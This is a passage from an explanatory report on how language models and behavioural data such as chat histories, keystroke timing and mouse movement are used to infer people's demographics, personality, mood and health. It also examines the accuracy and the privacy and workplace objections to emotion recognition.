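| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

F1 combines two ways of being right about a group. Llama called 237 people women, and 181 of them were, so its precision was 181/237, or 0.76. The cohort contained 360 women, so its recall, the share of them that it found, was 181/360, or 0.50. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either one is low:

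F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.61

The F1 score was 0.84 for men, and the weighted F1 for gender was 0.76. The weighted score averages the groups in proportion to their size, and men made up two-thirds of the cohort, so the score for women counts half as much as the score for men.

The gender result looks weaker when measured by plain accuracy. Llama was correct for 76% of users, but always guessing "man" would have been correct for 66%. The gain for age was similar, from 40% to 52%, and XGBoost did almost as well as Llama on that trait. The gain for country was much larger, with 81% correct compared with 43% for always guessing India. Predicting country also took little text, since the first 5% of the messages gave a weighted F1 of 0.70.

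Some of the clues to country were obvious. Most Brazilians write in Portuguese, which distinguishes them from the other three nationalities. Place names may also have remained. Zaman and Garimella say in some passages that they removed names, but in their description of the method they use name-finding software only to audit disclosures. The experiment shows that deleting self-descriptions does not make a chat history anonymous, but it is weaker evidence about how much style alone reveals.

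### Whom the model got wrong

The errors mainly affected particular groups. Llama classified 165 of the 360 women as men, but only 56 of the 697 men as women. It did not place 89 of the 190 Pakistanis and 51 of the 206 Nigerians in their own countries. With the full histories, it correctly identified none of the 59 people aged 45 or over.

To find out why, Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the explanations that Llama had written for its guesses. Four stereotypes recurred:

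- Questions about programming, Linux or finance suggested a man.
- Advanced technical skill suggested someone in the United States or Britain.
- Fluent English without local slang or currency suggested an American.
- An interest in modern software or career tools suggested someone young.

The first three associations could all lead a model to attribute the wrong traits to a woman in Lahore who asks for help with a server. A young man who asks the same question fits the stereotypes about sex and age, so the model infers those two traits correctly and exposes them.

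The evidence for the geographic stereotypes is somewhat thinner than Zaman and Garimella suggest. They report that Llama misclassified about half of the Pakistanis and a quarter of the Nigerians, "often as American or British". But it named the United States or Britain for only 113 people in the whole cohort, fewer than the 140 Nigerians and Pakistanis it failed to place. Its precision for India was 0.88, which implies it also assigned about 60 people from the other three countries to India, probably including some Pakistanis.

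The model's explanations are also imperfect evidence of how it reached its answers. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models can give plausible reasons that omit what influenced their answers. The pattern of errors fits the stereotypes, but a firmer test would replace the technical questions in a woman's history with other topics and check whether the model's guess changed.

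Current models would probably score higher. The researchers used a compressed version of Llama 3.3, which dates from December 2024. When they compared four open models on samples of 100 users, the smallest identified the country correctly for 68 and Llama 3.3 for 83, with similar gains for gender and age. Higher overall accuracy might not mean fewer errors for the women and older users whom Llama misread, though. The volunteers were younger, more technical and more fluent in English than most people in their countries. The guesses used only what people wrote, but an app can also record pauses and typing rhythms.

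### Chats compared with searches and videos

A subgroup of 212 Indian users also donated their Google searches, YouTube searches and YouTube viewing histories. Zaman and Garimella ran the same procedure on each source and added religion, education, income and voting preference. These are the weighted F1 scores:

| Source | Gender | Education | Religion | Income | Age bracket | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
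| ChatGPT | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Google searches | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| YouTube searches | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| YouTube viewing | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

The gender scores look better than they are because 174 of the 212 users were men, so always guessing "man" would have scored 0.74. Differences of a few hundredths also mean little in a group this small.

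The larger gaps make sense given how people use each service. Someone who wants to hear a prayer types its name into YouTube, which strongly suggests their religion. European privacy law gives that trait extra protection. Conversations reveal more about education, perhaps because people explain what they are working on. Viewing histories were the weakest source for five of the six traits, since they include videos that played in the background or that a relative watched on the same account.

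Income was hard to infer from any source because well-paid people search for ordinary things and students look up expensive ones. An online store would have the same problem. Llama tended to classify affluent users as middle-income, and some low earners as wealthy because they were curious about expensive things.

### Personality from likes and conversations

Most of this research describes personality using five traits, known as the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability (or its opposite, neuroticism). Researchers measure these traits with questionnaires, then check how closely a program's predictions follow the scores.

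In the Facebook data, the correlation was 0.43 for openness, 0.40 for extraversion and 0.30 or less for the other three traits. If scores are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.40 lets a program correctly guess whether someone is in the more extraverted half of the population about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Later work by Kosinski and others, recounted by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, found that a computer judged personality better than a work colleague when it had 10 likes, and better than a spouse when it had 300. The human judges filled in a ten-item questionnaire about the person, so the comparison was of how well people and computers predict test scores, which is a small part of knowing someone.

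In *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) collected 62,090 ChatGPT conversations from 668 people and trained a small language model, RoBERTa, to sort users into three levels of each personality trait. The model beat chance in several cases but not all. The abstract's best example is extraversion in chats about relationships and personal reflection, where accuracy was 44% above the baseline in relative terms. If the baseline were one in three, the model would have classified 48% of users correctly.

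News coverage made the result sound stronger. Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, gives a top accuracy of 61%, which is not typical. She also reports that the model predicted agreeableness and emotional stability well but conscientiousness poorly, and that it improved with longer histories.

*Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) reports much poorer results from models without special training. Three language models rated participants' personalities from interviews with 555 American adults about recent emotional and social experiences, and the study compared these ratings with the participants' own questionnaire answers. The highest correlation was 0.25 for a trait and 0.27 for a single question, on whether the person "tends to be lazy". Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement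 and 1 for perfect agreement, stayed below 0.10.

Nevertheless, when Zhu and colleagues ran one of the models three times on the same interviews, it gave nearly the same trait scores each time. An employer who reran the software to check a personality profile would be reassured by the similar scores, even though they don't show that the profile is accurate.

Several differences could explain why the two projects disagree. Cögendez and colleagues trained their model on people with known scores and had long histories of them. Zhu and colleagues used small or older models and a questionnaire with only two questions per trait. Training seems to help. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) describes InterviewBERT, a program trained on job-interview transcripts, whose predictions correlated with personality scores at 0.37 on average.

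A chatbot's questions also affect how accurately it can infer a user's personality. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (Peters, Cerf and Matz, 2024), people talked with a chatbot that then judged their personality. Its accuracy, measured by average correlation, was 0.44 when the researchers instructed it to draw out relevant information and 0.22 when they put more weight on natural conversation. A company that wanted personality profiles could therefore get more accurate ones by having its assistant ask more personal questions.

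### Why demographic traits are easier to recover

Llama 3.3 was tested in both lines of research. It named the right country for 81% of the ChatGPT users, but its extraversion ratings in the interview study correlated at −0.10 with the questionnaire, slightly worse than chance. The texts and the people differed, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the gap is wide.

One reason is that psychological traits are harder to measure. A survey can record someone's country with little error, but when the Facebook volunteers took the openness test twice, their two scores correlated at only 0.50. In standard test theory, even a prediction that captured people's true openness perfectly would correlate with a single test score at only about 0.71, the square root of 0.50. The 0.43 that Kosinski and colleagues got from likes is respectable compared with that limit.

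People's wording also reveals demographic traits more directly than personality. A user in Nigeria mentions naira, and a student in India asks about a particular entrance exam. No particular words identify an extravert, and an introvert and an extravert may ask for the same fix to the same spreadsheet. This would explain why Cögendez and colleagues had their clearest success with extraversion in chats about relationships.

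Feelings are also hard to infer because they change. Kosinski and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.17 for satisfaction with life, and suggested that passing moods had affected the questionnaire answers while likes had built up over years. Facts such as religion and country are usually easier to infer than personality or mood, although Llama was poor at guessing age. Anyone who tries to avoid harm by modeling only behavior, and so deletes the fields for personality and mood, removes the guesses that are most often wrong but does nothing to hide religion or country, which can be more dangerous to reveal.

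This pattern seems least likely to hold in conversations about mental health, because they are about distress. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) tested this with 240 artificial conversations. One language model played a person with a profile from a US health survey, and GPT-5.4 played the chatbot. GPT-5.4 then read each transcript and tried to recover 21 facts from the profile. It found enough evidence to guess at only 43% of the facts, and its first guess was right 76.5% of the time, so it correctly recovered about a third of the average profile.

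Demographic guesses were still more accurate on average, at 80% against 75% for mental health, but accuracy varied widely between questions. GPT-5.4 was right about marital status 93% of the time and about diagnosed mental health conditions 95% of the time, but only 51% of the time about how often the person felt depressed and 40% about how often they got emotional support. People state a diagnosis, whereas a model usually has to infer from hints how often they have a feeling.

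Real clients probably reveal less about their symptoms than these simulated ones did. When Wang and colleagues ran the same inference on transcripts of real counseling sessions, GPT-5.4 found evidence of how depressed the client was in 27% of the sessions, compared with 86% of the simulated chats. It found evidence of the client's sex in 86% of the real sessions and 25% of the simulated chats. The real transcripts came without profiles, so nobody could check whether its guesses were right.

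## What do hesitation and typing rhythm reveal about mood and health?

A phone or computer can record the timing of a person's keystrokes as well as the words. A shopper who pauses while entering her card number may be worried about the price, or she may have a sore thumb or be on a moving bus. Researchers have tested whether such timings reveal pain, depression, stress or neurological disease. They have found fairly strong links with diseases that affect movement, but weak and often inconsistent links with mood.

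### What the software measures

Most typing measures are calculated from the times when a person presses and releases each key. Hold time is how long a key is held down. The gap between keys can be measured from one release to the next press, or from one press to the next, which includes the hold time. Braund, Bal and colleagues (2025), in *Tapping into truth*, timed Australian teenagers typing on their phones. On average, the teenagers held a key for 79 milliseconds, and 221 milliseconds passed between one press and the next.

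The backspace rate is the number of backspaces divided by all keypresses, and it rises both when people make typing errors and when they rewrite sentences. Researchers measure scrolling by how far or how fast someone moves through a list before tapping an item. For mouse movement, they usually record the pointer's speed and the shape of its path, such as how often it changes direction.

### BiAffect, a keyboard that ignores the words

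BiAffect is a replacement smartphone keyboard from the University of Illinois. It records when a person presses a key and the kind of key, such as a letter, punctuation mark or backspace, but never the text. It is designed to monitor mood and thinking from this behavioral data alone.

In *Digital Phenotypes of Mobile Keyboard Backspace Rates*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) gave a mobile keyboard to 128 adults for up to four weeks. The 101 participants with a mood disorder had an average backspace rate of 16.5%, compared with 14.5% for the 27 without one, but the difference was not statistically significant.

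The researchers then used a statistical model to sort people into groups with low, medium and high backspace rates. Clinicians had rated the medium group as more depressed than the low group, by about two points on a standard scale, and the high group as having more symptoms of mania. But the high group contained only nine people, so its results are very uncertain. Its members' odds of elevated mood were 16 times those of the low group, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 205. Liu and colleagues chose the number of groups partly by how well the groups matched people's diagnoses, so that match is not independent evidence that the groups are meaningful.

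Liu and colleagues show how a clinician might classify someone whose backspace rate is 14%. Each of the three groups has a bell curve centered on its average rate, and the curve's height at 14% shows how well that rate fits the group. Liu and colleagues convert the heights directly into probabilities, which treats the groups as equally common. The last column of the table corrects for the groups' actual sizes.

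| Group | Average rate | Height of curve at 14% | Probability if groups are equal | Share of sample | Probability given group sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 11.2% | 7.01 | 53% | 37.5% | 45% |
| Medium | 18.0% | 5.87 | 45% | 54.4% | 55% |
| High | 26.8% | 0.24 | 2% | 8.1% | under 1% |

The correction moves this person from the low group to the medium one, which had the higher depression ratings. Either placement provides little information about their health, since 14 of the 27 people without a mood disorder were also in the medium group.

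A smaller BiAffect study, *Assessment of cognitive function in bipolar disorder with passive smartphone keystroke metadata* (Ajilore, Bark and colleagues, 2025), compared how irregularly 18 people with bipolar disorder and 12 without it typed. It measured irregularity with sample entropy, which is higher when earlier gaps between keystrokes are a poor guide to later ones. On average, the patients' typing was more irregular by 1.28 standard deviations. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a random patient would type more irregularly than a random person without the disorder about 82% of the time.

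That is a large difference, but the study had only 30 people, so the true effect size could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 2.1. The sample was also too small to separate the effects of the illness from those of medication, and lithium, a common treatment, can cause a tremor. Irregular typing was associated with larger swings in depressive symptoms and impulsive feelings, but not with average mood or energy. It might therefore help identify people whose mood is unstable without showing whether they are generally low or elated.

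The BiAffect findings also conflict with one another. *Digital Markers for Passive Remote Monitoring of Bipolar Disorder* (Kutcher, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 57 studies of phones, wearable devices and other sensors, including four that used this keyboard. Liu and colleagues linked mania to more backspacing, whereas an earlier, smaller study linked it to less. Both results are plausible, because someone in a manic state might make more errors or might not bother to correct them, but a program can't rely on both.

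### Typing after a trauma

The largest of these typing studies, *Smartphone Keystroke Biomarkers as Predictors of Adverse Neuropsychiatric Sequelae After Trauma* (Short, An and colleagues, 2026), analyzed data from 1,072 people who had gone to US emergency departments after car crashes, assaults, falls and other traumatic events. An app recorded how they typed and scrolled on their Android phones, and they answered questions about ten kinds of symptoms over eight weeks.

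The app produced 41 features, such as the time between consecutive characters, and summarized each in 23 ways, including its average and spread. With the resulting 943 variables, some will correlate with a symptom by chance. The researchers therefore looked for relationships in one random half of the data and tested them again in the other half. This is a good safeguard, but according to their description, they had already used all the data to choose the 50 most promising variables, so the second half was not entirely new.

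In the study by Short and colleagues, people who typed more slowly reported more pain, with correlations of 0.22 to 0.26. Slower use of the space bar went with more reexperiencing (reliving the trauma), with a correlation of 0.18, and slower scrolling went with more mental fatigue, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.19. The abstract gives a range close to 0.22 to 0.26 for all three symptoms together, but the detailed results show correlations that high only for pain. The researchers also tested depression and anxiety but report no confirmed link with either.

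The 24 variables that predicted pain were all versions of typing speed, so they amount to roughly one finding. It may have a simple physical explanation, since most participants had been in car crashes and a sore wrist slows typing. A system that interpreted slow typing as distress could be detecting a real health problem but mislabeling it.

Changes over time were harder to detect. Changes in a person's symptoms had a correlation of at most 0.10 with changes in their typing. For hyperarousal, a state of being constantly on edge, the typing measures flagged about half of the people who got worse and about half of those who didn't, which is no better than chance.

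Short and colleagues see more promise in the predictions that someone's pain, fatigue or bodily symptoms would not get worse. For pain, those predictions were right 75% to 79% of the time. But 77% of the participants did not get worse, so predicting that for everyone would have been about as accurate. They accept that typing measures may not be accurate enough to use alone.

Unlike BiAffect, the app in this study also collected the words people typed, which the researchers analyzed in a separate paper. A keyboard app has access to both the words and the typing rhythm, so users depend on the developer to record only the rhythm. The distinction between words and rhythm also matters in European rules on emotion recognition.

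### A null result in teenagers

Researchers often assume that depression changes typing because it can slow people's movements or make them restless. Braund and colleagues tested this with 895 Australian students aged about 13 or 14. The students copied a passage on their phones as fast as they could for 30 seconds and filled in a questionnaire about depressive symptoms. Psychomotor symptoms (slowness and restlessness) had no significant relationship with typing speed or the number of keystrokes. None of the nine depressive symptoms predicted the backspace rate.

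Appetite problems had a small link to the number of keystrokes. Each additional point on a scale from 0 to 3 went with about 4.6 more keystrokes, compared with an average of 97, so the highest and lowest ratings differed by about 14. Students who typed with only their right hand also made about 14 fewer keystrokes than those who used both, and boys made 13 to 15 fewer than girls. A program without data on how someone was holding the phone could easily misclassify a change of grip as a change in health.

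This study does not rule out a psychomotor effect. Copying a text at top speed for half a minute leaves little room for hesitation, unlike writing to a friend. The questionnaire also combines slowness and restlessness in a single item, although they could affect typing in opposite ways.

Earlier research gives no clear answer either. Braund and colleagues cite one study in which people with more depressive symptoms typed more slowly, and another that found this only when comparing each person with themselves over time. In their own earlier work with teenagers, more depressed participants typed slightly faster, but the link disappeared after they corrected for the number of tests.

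### Mouse movements and stress

The best evidence against a simple link between stress and mouse use is *Tracking stress via the computer mouse?* (Freihaut, Göritz and colleagues, 2021), an online experiment with 994 people. Participants counted shapes between mouse tasks such as clicking on circles and dragging them. In the high-stress version, the counting was very hard and the instructions described the tasks as a test of intelligence. The two groups reported different levels of stress, but neither standard statistics nor machine learning showed a clear, systematic difference in how they used the mouse.

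A weaker effect might appear only when researchers follow the same people over time. Freihaut and Göritz (2024), in *Show me How You Use Your Mouse*, tracked 179 people for 14 days and asked them every hour how they felt. The 10,760 recordings showed at best "weak and sporadic relationships" between mouse use and feelings.

Some office studies have had more positive results. *Computer Mouse Movements as an Indicator of Work Stress* (Banholzer, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2021) followed 70 employees for seven weeks. Neither the speed of the mouse nor its accuracy, measured by how rarely it changed direction, predicted stress on its own. Employees were more likely to report stress when they moved the mouse fast but inaccurately, or slowly but accurately. A shift of one standard deviation in both measures multiplied the odds of stress by 1.53. Employees reported stress about 10% of the time,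 so such a shift would raise the chance to about 15%.

The results may conflict partly because of what people were doing. Freihaut, Göritz and colleagues gave both groups identical tasks. In an office, a stressful hour may also involve different work, such as correcting a spreadsheet instead of reading email, and that alone could change how someone moves the mouse.

*Swiss researchers use typing, mouse clicks to detect office stress* (2023) reports that a model from ETH Zurich predicted how stressed people felt in an office environment better from typing and mouse use than from heart rate. This comparison alone does not show that the model's predictions were accurate. *One does not fit all*, a later study of 36 office employees, describes the earlier results as mixed and notes that few researchers have tested the idea in real workplaces.

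### Stronger results for neurological disease

Typing is much better at revealing diseases that affect movement. *Diagnostic accuracy of keystroke dynamics as digital biomarkers for fine motor decline* (Alfalahi, Khandoker and colleagues, 2022) combined results from 25 studies. For Parkinson's disease, the typing tests correctly identified 86% of people with the disease (sensitivity) and 83% of people without it (specificity). The figures were similar for mild cognitive impairment and early Alzheimer's disease.

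These figures may be too optimistic for everyday use, because many of the studies compared diagnosed patients with healthy volunteers, and people with early or unclear symptoms are harder to classify. The results still make sense, since Parkinson's disease directly affects how the fingers move, whereas sadness affects them only indirectly, if at all. They also mean that keyboard software that doesn't model feelings could still expose a serious illness, perhaps before the user knows about it.

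### What such results mean for one person

In the trauma study, typing speed had a correlation of about 0.25 with pain, so it accounts for only about 6% of the variation in pain (0.25 squared). If both measures follow bell curves, guessing from typing speed whether someone is in the half of the group with more pain would be right about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With a correlation of 0.10, the guess would be right 53% of the time.

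Even a better test would make many mistakes when used on everyone. Suppose an app screens 1,000 people for a condition that 10% of them have, with a sensitivity and specificity of 70%:

- Of the 100 people with the condition, it flags 70 and misses 30.
- Of the 900 people without it, it wrongly flags 270.
- It flags 340 people in total, and 70 of them, or 21%, have the condition.

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common the condition is among the people tested. The table compares this hypothetical app with one of the better pain measures from the trauma study and with the Parkinson's tests. The shares of people with Parkinson's are invented to show this effect.

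| Test | Sensitivity | Specificity | People with the condition | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical app | 70% | 70% | 10% | 21% |
| Worsening pain (Short and colleagues) | 44% | 61% | 23% | 25% |
| Parkinson's (Alfalahi and colleagues), specialist clinic | 86% | 83% | 50% | 83% |
| The same test in the general public | 86% | 83% | 1% | 5% |

Typing rhythm can therefore carry health information without any emotion label, even though most of the people a program flags may be healthy. The hypothetical app would expose the condition of 70 people and wrongly attribute it to 270 others. The harm depends on how the flags are used. A doctor could follow up with a few questions, and the 270 would lose a little time. An insurer might raise the price for everyone the app flagged, because as a group they are twice as likely as average to have the condition.

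### What longer records add

A longer record lets a program compare people with their own past behavior, so it doesn't mistake a habitually slow typist for an ill one. Kutcher and colleagues describe a small BiAffect study in which unstable typing speed predicted later depressive symptoms, but not mania. A personal baseline is not always enough, however, since in the trauma study changes within a person were harder to detect than differences between people.

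Repeated testing also gives a program more chances to be wrong. If the hypothetical app tested a healthy person once a week and its errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in four weeks would be 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. Requiring several flags in a row would reduce false alarms, but the app would detect real episodes later and miss short ones.

Longer typing records can also reveal things that a single session can't, such as when people sleep. In *Keying Into Cognition*, Ross, Tulabandhula and colleagues (2026) used BiAffect to estimate this. Someone who doesn't type between seven and nine one evening may be asleep or at dinner. If they usually type at that time, or typed shortly before and after the gap, they were probably awake. The method combines typing activity from neighboring hours and days to estimate each person's daily rhythm.

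Adding these sleep estimates improved predictions of participants' scores on a test of processing speed and task switching. Ross and colleagues had no independent record of when people slept, so the accuracy of the estimates is unknown. Still, a keyboard can collect enough data to estimate someone's bedtime without storing any of the words they type.

### Combining typing with other signals

Kutcher and colleagues found the most consistent signs of bipolar episodes in sleep, physical activity, movement between places, social contact and speech. Depressed patients, for example, tended to travel less and make fewer calls. These behaviors are closer than typing speed to the symptoms psychiatrists use for diagnosis, which may explain why they are more consistent signs.

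Programs that combine several signals have had mixed results. One used activity, sleep, heart rate and light exposure from 135 patients to predict mood episodes over the next three days, with an AUC of 0.95 to 0.98, where 1 is a perfect ranking. A related program for predicting depression a week ahead scored only 0.57 to 0.58, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Another had an AUC of 0.88 for mania but an F1 score of 0.25, probably because manic episodes were rare and many of its alarms were false.

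Kutcher and colleagues found that none of the prediction studies they assessed had tested its model on an outside dataset, and 60% of all the studies in the review had 50 or fewer participants. A model can learn the habits of a few dozen patients and then fail on new ones, so the highest scores are likely to fall when the models are used more widely.

Combining signals also increases the harm if the data leak or someone misuses them. Key timings might suggest that a person slept badly, but adding location and call records can also show where they spent the night and whom they phoned. Kutcher and colleagues warn that continuous monitoring could become a tool of surveillance or coercion, especially in psychiatry, where doctors can sometimes treat patients against their will. They recommend collecting only the signals that have proved useful for a patient's care. By that standard, current evidence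 would rarely justify recording typing rhythm to monitor mood.

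## Do the objections to emotion recognition apply to behavioral models?

Programs that look for signs of mood in typing or mouse use belong to affective computing, the study of how computers can detect, express and respond to emotion. Rosalind Picard of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology named the field in the 1990s and made the case for it in her book *Affective Computing*. She drew on studies of people with brain damage, which suggested that those who lose normal emotional responses also make worse decisions. Picard argued that if emotion contributes to human intelligence, computers need some ability to recognize it to work well with people. One of her examples was a piano-teaching program that could tell whether a pupil was interested or frustrated.

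Picard's approach turned physical signals such as heart rate and blood flow into data that a computer could analyze. Stark and Hoey (2021) recount in *The Ethics of Emotion in Artificial Intelligence Systems* that other designers objected almost immediately. Kirsten Boehner, Phoebe Sengers and others argued that emotions also take shape between people and depend on culture. They wanted computers to help people express their feelings to one another instead of measuring those feelings.

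Emotion measurement became a business anyway. Partnership on AI's *The Ethics of AI and Emotional Intelligence* describes how stores in 2019 chose public advertisements to suit shoppers' apparent moods, schools measured pupils' joy, and employers assessed job applicants' emotions in video interviews. *Technical Solutions to Emotion AI's Privacy Harms* (Chowdhary, Ingber and Andalibi, 2025) reports that supporters also hope the technology will make driving safer, relieve psychological distress and improve results at school.

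Critics argue that emotion recognition is unreliable, intrudes on people's inner lives, and lets institutions decide what someone feels. A developer might hope to avoid these objections by predicting only behavior.

### What a face shows about a feeling

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed research on whether facial movements reveal anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. It concluded that people make the expected face for an emotion more often than chance would predict, but not consistently enough for anyone to diagnose the emotion from the face.

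They judged the evidence by four criteria. For a scowl to reveal anger, these would require the following:

- **Reliability:** people usually scowl when they are angry.
- **Specificity:** they rarely scowl when they are not.
- **Generalizability:** the pattern holds across studies, cultures and situations.
- **Validity:** there is good evidence that the people in the studies really were angry.

Barrett and colleagues count reliability and specificity rates of 70% to 90% as strong evidence, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as weak. The largest analysis they cite combined 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, people made the expected face in 22% of emotional episodes, with rates for individual emotions ranging from 11% to 35%. The strength of the expression correlated with the measured emotion at 0.31. The analysis gave no overall figure for specificity because most studies had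 not reported how often people made the same face without the emotion.

That gap matters because emotion recognition software has to reason backward, from the face to the feeling. Suppose an employee is angry in 100 out of 1,000 moments at work and scowls in 22% of them, which is 22 scowls. Suppose she also scowls in 5% of the other 900 moments, when she is concentrating or confused. That adds 45 scowls:

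P(angry | scowl) = 22 / (22 + 45) = 0.33

A program that interpreted every scowl as anger would be wrong two times out of three and would miss 78 of every 100 angry moments. Only the 22% it would catch comes from research, and that figure is an average over several emotions.

Better cameras and software would detect scowls more accurately, but people would still scowl for reasons other than anger. In a 2017 competition, programs identified facial movements in everyday images with less than 83% accuracy, compared with over 90% in ideal laboratory conditions. Newer programs probably do better.

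### The case for some link

Most researchers who defend a link between expression and emotion do not claim that it is exact. Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro, who work in the basic emotion tradition, wrote in 2017 that no set of facial movements corresponds one-to-one with every experience of an emotion. In this tradition, each basic emotion has a typical expression that varies from case to case. People may also suppress the expression or follow social rules about what to show.

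*A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* offers an evolutionary explanation for why only some emotions have a distinctive facial expression. Showing fear of a dangerous animal can protect one's children, so a recognizable expression is useful. Envy and regret seem to have no such expression, perhaps because showing them helped less or did more harm.

Some evidence supports this more modest view. In 2021, Alan Cowen, Keltner and colleagues used a neural network to analyze six million online videos from 144 countries, and reported that 16 types of facial expression occurred in similar contexts around the world. But the network learned the names of the expressions from human raters, and the researchers did not ask the people in the videos how they felt. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional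 states*, actors posed for photographs in response to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotion categories, only fear, happiness and surprise had moderately reliable and specific expressions.

This dispute makes little practical difference for an employer's software. If people hide their anger at work, a program that looks for scowls will miss it, whether or not anger has a typical expression.

### Checking a forecast against later behavior

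When the criteria are not met, Barrett and colleagues recommend "neutral, descriptive terms", such as "smile" instead of "expression of happiness". This advice also supports behavioral labels such as "leaves when fees appear".

Behavioral forecasts, like a prediction that a shopper will leave, also avoid the problem of establishing what someone felt. Bodily measurements cannot establish this, since skin conductance can rise, fall or stay the same when people are angry. Researchers therefore rely on what participants report, what observers think the participants feel, or their own assumptions, such as that a spider causes fear. A program's "accuracy" at recognizing emotion may only be its agreement with such judgments.

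A store can apply the criteria for facial expressions to its own pattern, "leaves when fees appear." Suppose it has records of 40 visits by the shopper, half of them with a delivery fee. She left without buying on 12 of the 20 visits with a fee (60%) and on 11 of the 20 without one (55%). The fee made almost no difference, although the pattern looks fairly reliable if the store checks only the visits with a fee.

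This answers only part of the objection, because acting on a forecast can make it impossible to check. An employer who dismisses a worker because of a predicted 70% chance of quitting will not find out whether she would have stayed. To learn how accurate the forecasts are, the employer would have to not act on some of them and see what those workers do.

A behavioral pattern found across many users may also not apply to each of them. Stark and Hoey call the assumption that a relationship found in a group holds for every member the ecological fallacy, and it is as easy to commit with clicks as with faces. For example, delivery fees may drive away most of a store's customers but have no effect on a particular shopper, who leaves to compare prices.

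Stark and Hoey also warn that large-scale analyses of phone and keyboard data tend to treat patterns of behavior as inner states. *When machines misread our feelings* (2025), by IFOW, a British research institute on work, gives the example of software that labels changes in typing speed as emotion, although typing has only a weak and inconsistent link with mood. The validity objection applies in full to behavioral models that add such labels.

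### What workers object to

Emotion recognition could be intrusive even if it were perfectly accurate. For *Emotion AI at Work*, Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023) interviewed 15 American workers about the technology. Six knew that their employers used it. The other nine imagined that monitoring they already experienced, such as video surveillance, could also detect their feelings.

Several workers objected to the inference itself. One said his employer should care about his output, not about whether he felt "bad, sad, good or happy". Another did not want software to reveal even that she enjoyed her job. A social worker was willing to answer a survey about her feelings because she could choose what to say, but she did not want her employer to infer them from her writing or her body. Workers accepted that employers would pay attention to how professionally they behaved, but they distinguished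 this from trying to find out what they felt.

The constant monitoring was a separate burden. A customer service worker described software that analyzed her calls and prompted her to "smile more" when she did not sound cheerful enough. She and a healthcare aide, both Black women, had to stay pleasant with racist customers or patients while the software monitored them. Workers would have to perform the same way under a behavior-only system that counted smiles or friendly phrases, even if it never labeled an emotion.

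Other objections concerned what employers did with the results. One call center used video-based emotion tracking and other data to measure satisfaction and engagement. When the results suggested that an employee was unhappy with the job, managers began to doubt whether the employee was suited to it. In another case, a healthcare aide's colleague was pregnant but had not told her employer. When the employer complained that she was not warm enough with patients, she felt she had to reveal the pregnancy to explain herself. The employer later told her to improve or quit, and she left.

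In the pregnancy case, a record of shorter conversations and fewer smiles could have led to the same complaint and disclosure without emotion recognition. A behavior-only model would have made no explicit claim about the woman's feelings, but it would not have protected her from exposure or from losing her job.

The interviews cannot show how much of the workers' discomfort came from the emotion label. Roemmich and colleagues did not compare emotion recognition with equally constant monitoring of behavior alone, and 15 people are too few to represent workers in general. They cite a survey by Zhang and colleagues that comes closer to such a comparison. Respondents considered many uses of video analysis and were less comfortable with detecting employees' moods to predict productivity than with the average use. This suggests that the label matters, but the scenario also involved an employer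 and a judgment of performance, either of which could have added to the discomfort.

Researchers could separate these causes by describing a monitoring system to two groups, keeping the cameras and the effect on promotion the same and changing only the output. One group would read that the system labels a worker "unhappy", and the other that it reports the worker "speaks less than last month". If both groups objected equally, removing emotion labels would do little to answer their concerns.

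### Who decides what the behavior means

A person usually has some authority on how she feels. Emotion recognition can take that authority away, especially when its supporters claim it is more accurate than asking people. Stark and Hoey point out that basic emotion theory, which many commercial systems are based on, treats expressions as hard to control and therefore as evidence of what someone "really" feels. Under this theory, a worker who denies being angry may seem to be hiding it.

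One teacher in the interviews had an employer that analyzed her voice and face during remote lessons. She said the employer used the results to tell teachers how they should feel about their lesson plans and warned them that they might not be rehired. She learned to control her face and tone of voice so that the software would not register stress. Stark and Hoey describe the more general risk that people will adjust themselves to fit a measurement that seems objective, even if it matches their experience poorly.

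Behavioral measurements can have the same effect. If a company rewards quick replies, employees will send quick replies, including useless ones. Reply speed then becomes a less accurate measure of their work, but the company may go on treating it as objective.

### "Disengagement score" and "churn risk"

A company that replaces the label "unhappy" with a "disengagement score" may, in practice, still be attributing a mental state. "Disengaged" sounds like a description of behavior, but in ordinary English it also means that someone has stopped caring. Suppose the company's software gives an analyst a score of 82 out of 100 because she has sent fewer messages, replied more slowly and spoken less in meetings. She explains that she has spent the month writing a long report alone. No agreed outcome could prove the score wrong, so her manager can accept her explanation or decide that she has lost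 interest.

"Churn risk", the risk that a customer will leave, can by contrast be a precise forecast, such as a 70% chance that a customer will cancel within 90 days. If the forecasts are accurate, about 70 of every 100 customers with that score will cancel in that time. The company can check this without deciding how any of them feel.

If staff start to call all 100 customers "disloyal", the forecast becomes a judgment about their attitudes. That judgment would be wrong for many of the 30 who stay and for those who cancel because they have moved abroad. The risk is greater with employees, because a manager who sees a high predicted chance that someone will quit may stop offering them training or promotion. The worker might then leave for that reason, which would make the forecast look correct.

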